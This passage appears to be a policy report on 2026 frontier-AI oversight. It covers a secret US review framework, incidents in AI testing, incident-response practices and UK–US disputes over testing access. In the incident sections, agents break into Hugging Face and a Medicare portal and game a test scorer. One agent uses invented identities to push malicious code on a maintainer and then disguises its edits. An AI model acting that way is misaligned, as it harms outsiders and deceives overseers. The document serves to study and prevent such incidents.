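The benchmark measures only cyber abilities, so the American review covers just one of the four risks that every signatory of the EU's Code has to assess. It omits chemical and biological weapons, loss of control and large-scale manipulation, as well as social harms such as discrimination. A model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at planning laboratory work would never become a covered model. This gap matters in practice, because in September Anthropic disclosed that it had shut down several attempts by scientists to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons. CAISI's agreements fill part of the gap, because its mandate includes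 biological and chemical risks, but they are voluntary as well.

### The unpublished framework

The 60 days ended on 1 August. Two days later, a White House official said that the framework had been complete by the deadline but would not disclose its contents or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order had called for officials to design the framework "with AI developers", but Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had still not seen the details on the morning of the first briefing, 4 August, according to people familiar with the plans quoted in Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*.

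That day, Axios's *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cited three sources who said the White House did not intend to publish the framework and would give the details only to participating companies. The framework was still unpublished when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September, and the White House did not answer the network's repeated requests for comment.

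Little is known about the framework's contents. Semafor expected it to resemble the evaluations already under way. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* cites a Politico report that the review would cover only the top models from US developers and exempt cheaper ones. If that is right, the review would not cover Chinese open-weight models, however capable.

Attempts to get the text released have failed. An alliance of left-wing and right-wing groups asked for its publication in September (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration that month, but the Office of the National Cyber Director then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release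 Information on AI Testing Framework*. On 13 October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The administration is not known to have published the text since.

Only one model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, is publicly known to have gone through the review. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in early September that the company had submitted it, and he called the process "productive". Other models may have been reviewed, since neither companies nor officials have to disclose a review or its findings. Anthropic's Mythos 5 can't have gone through the finished process before its release, because it came out a week after Trump signed the order, before the framework existed.

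The best argument for the review's secrecy is that the review exists mainly to give the government a head start. A columnist in Semafor argued that early knowledge of a model's ability to carry out attacks could be strategically valuable, and that a government would want to keep it private. He also doubted that any agency could truly certify a model as safe, so he thought the White House had little to hide. Publishing the test tasks would also let developers train their models on them.

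These are good reasons to classify the benchmark and the results, but they don't explain why companies outside the process can't read the definition of a covered model or the rules for choosing partners. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that a hidden framework cannot reassure the public because outsiders can't check who the evaluators are or whether their assumptions are sound. *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, the same text in Homeland Security News Wire, concedes that details useful to attackers should stay secret. The EU has shown that rules can be published without revealing such details, since its Code is public but the reports that companies file under it can stay confidential.

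### Voluntary or mandatory

People who opposed any review mostly feared that it would slow American companies. Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the draft order but accepted that a developer taking part would release later than one that stayed out. They also cited Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who had counted six model releases in one three-month period. If all six had been covered, the government would have been testing about six models at any one time under a 90-day review, and about two under a 30-day review. Trump's cut to 30 days therefore removed much of the delay for companies and much of the workload for testers.

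Nothing public suggests that the review has since delayed a model. Altman did not complain of a delay to Astra, and Anthropic chose to limit the release of Mythos Preview before any order existed. Only one case is known, which is thin evidence, but so far it does not support the fear of delays.

Sacks's worry that a voluntary review would turn into licensing has held up better. By October Conner was calling the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in his title. A company that wants government contracts, or hopes to avoid export controls, may not feel free to refuse an invitation from the NSA. But officials could have used the export controls on Anthropic's models without the order. Frazier and Rozenshtein had argued that dropping the order would leave companies dealing with officials through back channels, with no stable rules. The White House then adopted rules but kept them secret,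 so outsiders can hardly spot improper pressure any better than before.

The complaint about favouritism comes mainly from smaller developers. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports critics' warning that the government might be quietly deciding who gets a head start. This has partly happened already, since large companies saw the framework in August while open-source developers were mostly left out. If only the top American models are covered, a small company has nothing to submit today, but it still can't tell how close its next model is to the threshold or how to become a trusted partner. A security firm with early access to a model like Mythos can also offer customers protection that its rivals can't. There is no public evidence that officials have chosen partners for political reasons, but this can't be ruled out without a list of partners or published criteria.

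Other critics think the review is too weak. Bannon's group wanted it to be compulsory. In July, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development, which goes well beyond what a month's review of a new model can achieve. OpenAI supported the voluntary order in May, and on 9 September it called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. OpenAI has a commercial motive, though that doesn't make the proposal wrong. A company that already submits its models would lose little if the law required it to, and would gain if its competitors had to do the same.

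The events of 2026 partly answer this criticism. Anthropic told officials about Mythos though no law required it to, AISI tested the model by agreement, and OpenAI submitted Astra. Voluntary review has worked with companies that wanted to cooperate. Its critics worry most about a case that has not yet arisen, in which testers find something alarming and the company wants to release the model anyway. The order gives the government no way to stop such a release. Companies that signed a separate White House accord in the autumn agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, but that accord is also voluntary.

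Frazier and Rozenshtein concluded that stable rules must come from Congress, because a president who cancelled an order after a telephone call could cancel a review just as easily. A law could require every developer above the threshold to submit its models, and could let officials postpone a release while someone fixes a serious flaw. Developers would need to be able to read the threshold, since a company can hardly comply with a rule if it isn't allowed to know whom the rule covers.

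## June–October 2026: Agents act outside their tests, and governments plan for incidents

The American review takes place shortly before a model's release. In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into outsiders' computer systems, or tried to, while companies and government testers were still training or testing them, so a review at release would have come too late. Governments had focused on release because that is when the public first gets to use a model. They now had to plan for harm from unreleased models.

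### An agent opens a Medicare portal

On 18 June an unreleased OpenAI model opened non-public statistics on a data portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in a speech reported in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* that the agent had been looking for information about public spending on medicines. The Australian government was not aware of the agent opening any personal medical records and found no evidence of a wider compromise.

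OpenAI learned of the access only in August, while reviewing its training incidents. It emailed the government at a publicly available address on 10 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). That was 84 days after the agent got in. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public in late September.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He said the company had wanted more of the facts first, but had since learned that it is "better to inform even with partial information" (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). OpenAI confirmed that its agents had reached data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state government websites. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might have gone undiscovered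 if OpenAI had not sent the email.

The government set up a task force, began reviewing its own IT systems and considered whether OpenAI had broken Australian law. It also considered a legal duty to report such incidents, which OpenAI said it would welcome.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was reviewing its records because of a larger incident. Between 11 and 13 July, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a US company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their cyber abilities. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July, four days later, that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

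METR's independent investigation, published on 26 August, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were trying mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, and less to steal the answers.

That finding makes test scores harder to trust, because an agent that studies the scorer may get a high mark without having the ability the test is supposed to measure. UK AISI reported on 21 July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

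OpenAI slowed its testing and kept its largest planned training run on hold for part of August. It also stopped internal work on its Astra model until that work met stricter security controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. On 20 September, an agent in a training run reached an outside chatbot despite the new controls, Press Trust of India reported, and OpenAI paused much of the remaining work on its most capable models.

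In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, OpenAI said it now believed frontier training should take place without live internet access. The company no longer relies on isolation alone. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the closed system, and it monitors every internal use of a model with tools.

The US government had no published guidance for this kind of incident when the break-in happened. Its agencies issued some three months later.

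### AISI's own tests go wrong

UK AISI, a government tester, also had an incident in July, while it was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one using seven models in 122 runs. It gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters, as was standard in its cyber tests. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, all between 25 and 28 July. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol.

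In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. Agents also sent harmful files to real people and left behind accounts and messages that later agents found and used.

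UK AISI found no real-world harm, but it said that in several cases human vigilance had only narrowly prevented it. Scientific American highlighted the institute's judgment that this was its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Within about an hour, staff had stopped all the runs, isolated the machines and disabled internal access to the most capable models. Before publishing its account, AISI told GitHub, which hosts the open-source project, and worked with it to remove what the agent had left there.

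According to OpenAI, the agents were trying to complete their task, but AISI classed their actions as unsanctioned because the task did not require them and they involved real accounts and services outside the range.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped. Irregular, a private company that tests models for developers, had left its internet connection open by mistake. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that some models then also took offensive action in the real world.

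### How much the 19 actions prove

Of the 122 runs, 43 used Mythos 5, which went out of bounds in nine of them, about one in five. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 runs. These rates are unreliable because the runs were not independent. Most of the out-of-bounds actions belonged to one sustained line of activity, and some agents built on what earlier ones had left behind.

The other five models did nothing unsanctioned in their 44 combined runs, but about nine runs each is too few to show that they never would.

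People can also disagree about whether the models or the testers were at fault. UK AISI had removed the filters, opened the connection and never told the agents to keep away from real people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the agent believe it could not finish without going beyond the task. But some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed for the intended solution, so the mistake can't fully explain the behaviour. AISI could not tell when an agent understood that its targets were real.

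AISI then studied the behaviour in a closed simulation. GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber filters off, carried out an unrequested *supply-chain attack* in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. Such an attack corrupts software that other people rely on. The result makes it harder to blame July's events on one badly configured exercise, though it is little evidence of how models behave with their filters on.

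UK AISI planned to tighten control over which outside addresses an agent can reach, add monitoring that can block an action during a test, and check that each task can be solved in the intended way. It also began auditing past tests for behaviour it might have missed, and was settling the scope of an independent review with METR.

On 1 October, two months after the incident, UK AISI published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that still remained. AISI had resumed testing by 12 October, when Narayan said it was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

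### Rules for models still in development

Also on 12 October, UK AISI described the technical practices it thought frontier developers most urgently needed, and how it would work with industry to develop them. This was a new subject for AISI, which had become known for testing models around their release. Developers have to follow such practices throughout training, and an outside tester who arrives after the model is finished cannot tell whether they did.

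Four days later, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and CAISI, published ten voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and evaluation. The practices define a *control incident* as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains that a control incident differs from an ordinary cybersecurity incident because the AI system is the source of the incident rather than its target.

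The definition covers implicit limits as well as explicit ones, so the actions of AISI's agents would count even though nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. It excludes actions that an attacker caused by feeding the agent hidden instructions. This exclusion could be hard to apply to the AISI case, where one agent left instructions that others followed. An investigator would have to decide whether the first agent was an "adversarial source" for the rest.

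The table pairs the main practices with the failures they address. The sources for the American practices are The National Law Review and The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

| What the developer or tester should do | Who proposes it | Failure it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Let agents reach only approved addresses, through a monitored gateway | US agencies; AISI plans similar controls | AISI's agents had open internet access, and Irregular's had it by accident |
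| Monitor a test live and be able to block actions | AISI | AISI's general security monitoring noticed the activity up to three days after it began |
| Check that the task has a solution within the rules | AISI | Faulty instructions made some of AISI's tasks look impossible |
| Use each test environment only once where possible, and check that agents can't contact each other | US agencies; OpenAI | Agents shared messages in the Hugging Face attack |
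| Start or resume work only when senior leaders accept the risk | US agencies | AISI had judged open access acceptable for older models and did not revisit this soon enough |
| Report control incidents and near misses, and tell the public as early as feasible | US agencies | Australia waited 84 days for OpenAI's email |

AISI had opened the connection so that agents could download the tools they needed, as a human attacker would. A fully isolated agent may fail at tasks it could otherwise do, and its score would then understate the danger. AISI hopes to keep most of the realism by allowing some addresses and blocking others. OpenAI has gone further for training, where realism matters less than in a capability evaluation.

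Under the American practices, operators should expect agents to frequently find misconfigurations and weak points. September's events at OpenAI support that assumption, so practices that limit damage after a control fails are at least as important as those meant to keep an agent contained.

Practices like these can become a standard in stages. The American practices already build on NIST's guidance for cybersecurity incidents, and members of a NIST working group on agents commented on them, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. If several developers adopt similar controls, a standards body can write down the controls they share, and a law or government contract can then require them.

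Only some of the practices are ready for this. An inspector can test a rule about network access by trying to reach a forbidden address from inside. A rule that senior leaders must be satisfied with the risk needs more work, because a careless company can comply with just a signature.

### What an incident plan needs

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a study of American preparedness by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the think tank CNAS, appeared in November 2025, before any of these incidents. It argued that a government needs to know what AI can do, change policy quickly, and contain the damage when something goes wrong. The summer's events showed that the ability to contain damage was largely missing.

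Responding to an incident starts with detecting it. Hugging Face detected its own intruder, but Australia learned of its intrusion from an email sent by the company whose model had got in. Relying on developers alone leaves undetected whatever they overlook, and victims can miss quiet intrusions like the one at Medicare. Japan AISI, the British institute's Japanese counterpart, has published criteria for incident readiness that assume incidents are inevitable. The criteria assess whether an organisation can see what its AI system is doing and contain it. An organisation that can't tell how far an incident has spread may have to shut down much more than necessary.

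The government then has to hear about the incident. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a May workshop, distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. Information sharing is a continuous exchange among companies, researchers and governments so that all of them can learn. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority about a particular event. A company that has no designated authority to notify, or doesn't know of one, may write to a general address, as OpenAI did.

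A deadline for a first report, like the 2 to 15 days in the EU's Code, would have helped more than an address. Kwon said OpenAI delayed because it wanted more facts, but there are always more facts to gather. OpenAI learned of the Medicare access in August, so it waited between 10 and 40 days to report it. Even a two-day limit, though, would not have shortened the six weeks or more that OpenAI took to notice the access.

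Someone also needs the authority to act. AISI could halt its own runs within an hour because it was in charge of them, but it had no authority to halt a test at OpenAI.

*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a 2025 proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, would turn an enlarged CAISI into a centre for emergency assessment. The centre would cost $67 million to $155 million a year, about 7 to 15 times CAISI's current funding ceiling. Its director could warn the National Security Council directly, call emergency meetings of senior officials and put urgent threats into the president's daily intelligence briefing. These channels would get a warning to the president quickly, but would not by themselves let anyone stop a training run. The proposal therefore calls on the White House to check which existing emergency laws would apply and where Congress would need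 to add powers, including the power to demand evidence after an incident.

Egan and colleagues recommend preparing policies for particular scenarios. This is cheaper than a new centre, and it suits incidents where the first hours matter. Officials could decide beforehand who may order a shutdown, on what evidence and for how long.

Containment involves more than switching the model off. Under the American practices, operators should have a shutdown policy that also applies when monitoring fails or someone tampers with it. They should also preserve as much of the model and its environment as investigators need, and check that the controls work before restarting. In AISI's case, stopping the agent did not remove the accounts and code it had left on somebody else's platform, so a plan also needs contacts at the companies that host such material.

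Help for the people affected is the least developed part of the proposals. Hugging Face has its own engineers, but an open-source maintainer may be a volunteer who has to work out whether the people pressing him are real. AISI and GitHub notified the users the agent had contacted. None of the proposals explains in detail who should pay for repairs, or how a small organisation would prove which company's agent had attacked it.

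The affected party may also be in another country. By early October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, but when a company notifies each organisation separately, no government learns about all the incidents. Egan and colleagues want the United States to discuss real-time incident response with foreign partners and adversaries. The incident channel that the United States and China announced in September would be one place for such discussions.

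Governments have rehearsed very little of this. In 2024 CISA held its first exercise with companies on AI incidents, a four-hour simulation of a cyberattack involving an AI-enabled system. According to SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise*, participants looked for ways to share information and for procedures officials and companies could use together. A cyberattack usually has a human attacker to identify, but in the incidents of summer 2026 the organisation responsible was a company or agency that had meant no harm and held most of the evidence.

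In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told officials to include AI in existing emergency plans. Ten months later, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) still described its work as sketching the problem. Egan and colleagues recommend regular exercises that include companies and non-profits, and a formal review after each real incident. A good first exercise would start from the Medicare case. An email containing only some of the facts would arrive at a general address, and officials would have to find out who is in charge.

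### Plans in Britain and Australia

In his speech of 12 October, Narayan said that the British government would develop procedures for containing incidents involving AI agents and supporting the people affected. He also told developers that they should "not release the system" if they could not adequately control the risks. That advice is sensible, but it would not have prevented the summer's incidents, because they happened in training and testing.

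In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded that procedures were not enough. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists ten gaps in British safeguards, including weak controls on training and internal use, and no duty to report incidents. The MPs want a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could pause high-risk training and testing, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Companies would have to report near misses as well as incidents. The committee also found that people harmed by AI lack adequate routes to compensation. Narayan's procedures would have to address this if they are to offer people more than advice.

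One reason to keep the regulator separate from AISI is that companies give AISI access voluntarily, and they might give less to a body with the power to punish them. Such a body might also be slower to publish an unflattering account of its own mistakes like the one AISI published.

Australia moved faster. On 12 October the leaders of its parliamentary inquiry, one from each main party, wrote to the prime minister recommending independent safety audits, with expert access to company systems, and clear deadlines for reporting incidents. They also wanted the country's signals intelligence agency to get early access to new models from any company that trains frontier models in Australia, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*. The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reported an accusation that the government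 had vetted the letter, as well as one senator's worry about interference.

On 10 November the government announced mandatory requirements for frontier AI companies operating in Australia. The companies would have to allow independent evaluation and report incidents promptly, and a new AI safety regulator would enforce these requirements. The committee's final report was out by 24 November, when Dynamic Business covered it in *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. The report makes 46 recommendations, none of which changes the law by itself.

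Two of them bear directly on the Medicare case. The first would give evaluators inside the laboratories what Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) calls "employee-like access". Such an evaluator might not have noticed the breach in June, since OpenAI's own staff did not, but from August onwards an independent evaluator could have pressed the company to tell the Australian government.

The second would stop regulators from penalising a company based on what it must disclose about an incident, although they could still investigate independently. Companies have less reason to hide an incident if their report can't be used against them. The risk is that a company could repeatedly report incidents promptly and face no consequences because investigators find little beyond what it has told them. Kwon did not give fear of a penalty as the reason for OpenAI's delay, so the protection would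 work best alongside a firm deadline.

Most frontier models are trained outside Australia, where Australian inspectors have no right of entry. The committee suggests that foreign laboratories could meet the requirements through the network of national AI safety bodies. American or British evaluators would then carry out the evaluations for Australia, provided their governments let them share their findings.

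## April–November 2026: Which allies may test American models

The Australian committee's idea of having British or American evaluators examine models on Australia's behalf would work only if those evaluators had access to the models. In April, Britain's AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview and was reportedly the only government body outside the United States to do so. By late September, Anthropic had released a newer Mythos model without giving it to AISI, and the White House had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from British testers.

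### The dispute by date

British ministers rarely say which models AISI can access. Asked in a written question in January whether AISI had tested the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release, Narayan replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on such matters. Much of the dispute therefore became public through unnamed officials.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who stands behind the claim |
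|---|---|---|
| April | AISI tests Mythos Preview | AISI, on the record |
| 12 June | The US government bars foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic, on the record; the government's letter |
| 26 June | The US government lets selected organisations use Mythos 5 | A letter from the commerce secretary, quoted in the press |
| 30 June | Fable 5 becomes available worldwide again | Anthropic and the commerce secretary, on the record |
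| 1 September | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 to US organisations only | Anthropic and AISI's director, on the record |
| 24 September | The press reports that the White House has asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI | A US official, a British official and one other person, all unnamed |
| 11–12 October | Britain announces that AISI can test the latest models | A press report, then Narayan on the record |

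On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of "only a handful of organisations" to get both Mythos and Fable before release. AISI was still using Mythos 5 in July, when some of its agents attacked outside targets. Ticong, in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, points out that Anthropic had also limited Mythos 5 to selected US organisations, so that limit alone can't explain why AISI did not get Mythos 5.1.

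ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that this was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. British officials told the Financial Times they saw a "wider protectionist shift" among US technology companies. Anthropic's announcement suggests instead that the US government was behind the limits on access. The company wrote that it was coordinating with the government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad, according to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*.

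Politico reported the White House's request on 24 September. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* relays that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and a senior US official said "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". According to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. On the record, the British government said only that AISI continued to work closely with the US government and both companies.

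The American official's claim is hard to check. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, told a parliamentary committee that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Astra also went through the American review, so AISI may have received it only after US agencies had finished. If so, US agencies were already testing first, and the change in September was that a model did not reach AISI at all.

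Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph article that announced the reversal. The gap was longer for Mythos, at almost six weeks between the release of version 5.1 and Narayan's announcement on 12 October. The only model Narayan named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but the reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. AISI's December results are better evidence that access returned, because they include pre-release testing of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

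NDTV Profit reported that Narayan had lobbied for the change and credited a summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. Neither government has published the terms.

### Is using a model the same as exporting it?

The June restriction was a legal order from the Commerce Department, which told Anthropic on 12 June to deny Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to every foreign national, inside the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The two are the same underlying model, but Fable, which Anthropic had put on general sale, has safeguards that Mythos partly lacks. Anthropic switched both off for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

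Officials had heard of a way around Fable's safeguards from Amazon's chief executive, who passed on a warning from a researcher at the company, according to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the method essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and that other public models could find the same flaws. AISI, US officials and private testers had spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards before the launch without finding a *universal jailbreak*, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

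Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains the legal basis:

1. The Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department control the export of sensitive technology. The detailed rules are the Export Administration Regulations.
2. Under Part 744 of those rules, the department can send a company a confidential "is informed" letter, which tells it that it now needs a licence to export a particular item.
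3. The letter to Anthropic cited section 744.22, which concerns military-intelligence uses in a fixed group of countries that includes Russia, China and Venezuela. It also cited a provision of the Act on interim controls for emerging technology essential to national security.
4. To reach foreigners living in the United States, the department relied on the idea of a *deemed export*. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil counts as exporting it to that person's country.

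Step 3 fits badly because the order covered all foreign nationals, including Britons and Canadians, and the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models served. Step 4 depends on what "release" means. A customer sends a prompt and gets an answer but never sees the model's parameters or code. In 2016 the department wrote that potential access alone does not release a technology, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

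The department's best counterargument would be *distillation*, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the replies. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the rules exclude ordinary compiled software from deemed exports, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct its source code with enough effort. The possibility of laborious copying is therefore a weak reason to treat every reply from a model as a release. Handing over the model's parameters probably would count as a release.

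A company sued on 23 June. Three days later the department dropped the licence requirement for a list of trusted organisations and for Anthropic's foreign staff. By 30 June the government had withdrawn the restriction and access to Fable was back worldwide, but the government had not settled whether the restriction was lawful. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026).

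If access counts as export, Washington can require a licence for any test by a foreign government; otherwise it can only make requests. Press accounts of the September events describe a request and mention no licence, but the company had good reason to agree, having lost its best product for more than two weeks in June. Constantin (2026) writes in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that by July the administration was already dictating which companies could get new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

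### Should American agencies go first?

The unnamed US official said the White House wanted time to secure American systems before sharing the model with partners, because a model that finds software flaws is dangerous to anyone who has not yet fixed them. The British government replied that "these risks do not stop at national borders".

Testing by AISI seems unlikely to add much risk of a leak, so secrecy is a weak reason for delay. In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to more than 50 companies and other organisations. Some of AISI's staff come from the intelligence agencies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), and Britain already shares intelligence with the United States. AISI's own July incident, which mostly involved Mythos 5, gave Washington a better reason for caution, but the official did not mention it. Requiring tighter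 network controls would have addressed that incident more directly than a rule about who tests first.

Testing takes longer if the two countries test one after the other. The American review takes up to 30 days. If it takes all 30 and AISI then needs 20 working days, or about 28 calendar days, testing ends on day 58, while parallel tests would end by day 30. If the company gives its trusted partners two weeks of access after the American review and then releases the model on day 44, AISI will finish testing two weeks after the public release.

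A second tester also finds flaws that the first one misses. Suppose CAISI would miss a given flaw in a model's safeguards 40 per cent of the time and AISI 50 per cent. If their methods are independent, both would miss it only 20 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.5). The second round of testing benefits Americans as much as Britons. In their documents this summer, the companies credited AISI with several discoveries and CAISI with none.

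Mythos Preview found flaws in every major operating system, and British hospitals run the same systems as American ones. When a manufacturer fixes a flaw during the American head start, its customers in allied countries also get the fix, but not the warning that would lead them to disconnect exposed machines or speed up their repairs. AISI estimates that open-weight models reach the cyber ability of closed ones in four to seven months, so an ally that gets access a month late loses between a seventh and a quarter of its time to prepare.

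A short head start is defensible for test results, especially a list of unfixed flaws, but it is a much weaker reason to keep a close ally from testing at all. Both countries could test at the same time and agree to keep the findings secret until the most urgent flaws were fixed.

### What the Network agreed in Seoul

During these disputes, the Network's ten members, including the United States, kept developing common methods. They had published a list of practices and open questions in February. In July they met in Seoul, alongside a machine learning conference, and completed their first guidance. *Best Practice* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) is meant for testers who did not develop the model, and it builds on earlier guidance from NIST. It covers *automated evaluations*, in which software, often another AI model, grades the answers.

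An evaluator should first write down why it is testing and exactly what it wants to measure, such as the ability to answer graduate-level science questions. This limits what anyone can later claim from the score. The evaluator then looks for existing tests that fit the purpose, are not too easy for frontier models and are unlikely to have been in their training data. A human score on the same test helps readers judge whether a score of 10 per cent is good or bad.

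The members say that models should always be scored the same way, but that the instructions and settings need not be identical, because a prompt that suits one model can make another perform worse. An evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do should adapt the prompts to it, while one who wants to compare models under identical conditions should use the same prompts for all of them.

Adapting prompts can inflate the score. Suppose a tester tries 20 prompts on the same 100 questions, the model's true success rate is 50 per cent with each, and the results vary independently. The best of the 20 will score about 59 per cent on average, by luck alone. The guidance therefore divides the questions into three separate groups:

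- two to five questions for exploring how the model behaves
- 70 to 80 per cent for tuning the prompts and settings
- 20 to 30 per cent for the final score, which the evaluator does not look at during tuning

Setting questions aside for tuning makes the final score less precise. If only 25 of 100 questions count towards that score, the standard error for a model that gets 70 per cent right doubles, from about 4.6 percentage points to about 9.2. The members call the percentages a rule of thumb, and an evaluator with thousands of questions can use a smaller share for tuning. If an evaluator has only a few dozen expensive tasks, any split leaves uncomfortably few for tuning, scoring or both.

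The guidance recommends small trials before the full run and several attempts at each question. Evaluators should keep the full inputs and outputs and record the model version, the company serving it, the code and all the settings. In the first joint test, in 2024, differences in such details changed the scores. If an AI model does the marking, people should check a sample of its decisions. Evaluators should read the records for signs of cheating, such as looking up answers online or deleting a check the model has failed. Their reports should give a range of uncertainty, state whether safeguards were on, and mention any case in which the model wrote that it was being tested.

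The members do not know whether a version of a test that uses less computing power counts as good practice, or what a tester with a limited budget should do first. Nobody can yet measure how often a model detects that it is being tested when its output does not show this. The guidance also does not cover how to interpret results, the first step in a government's decision.

The guidance's largest omissions are tests of agents, safeguards, uplift and a model's tendencies. AISI's cyber ranges test agents, so the guidance does not fully cover the kind of test that made Mythos a diplomatic problem. The members note that many of the practices also apply to agents, which they plan to cover next, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

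### Shared methods without shared models

A country that can't get unreleased models can still use these methods on open-weight models and on products already on sale. It can learn what its citizens can do with AI today, but little about upcoming models. With a closed model, it also usually can't switch off the safeguards to measure the underlying ability.

The records that the guidance calls for would also help it check its partners' results. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which Canada's institute wrote for the Network, argues that evaluators should disclose enough for others to understand and trust a result, but withhold sensitive material such as test questions on biological weapons and details of successful jailbreaks.

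The advice to withhold this material is sensible for a public report, but an ally would need it to check the most alarming findings, so governments also need a confidential way to exchange it. Britain and Canada plan to use their intelligence partnership. UK AISI announced that it had agreed in May with its Australian counterpart to work together on evaluation practice and share research findings.

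Two other members addressed questions that matter to countries with small budgets. France's INESIA recommends that evaluators first identify which decision a test will inform and what result would change it, then start with light tests and go further only if these reveal something. Singapore's institute examines whole products instead of models alone. A health ministry that buys a chatbot can follow Singapore's approach without special access, because it controls the product's data, tools and users.

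A second tester helps by finding flaws the first one missed, but institutes that all use the same tests and the same marking software will tend to miss the same flaws. The members would benefit from standardising how they record and report results while leaving each other free to invent new tests.

### What dependent countries can do

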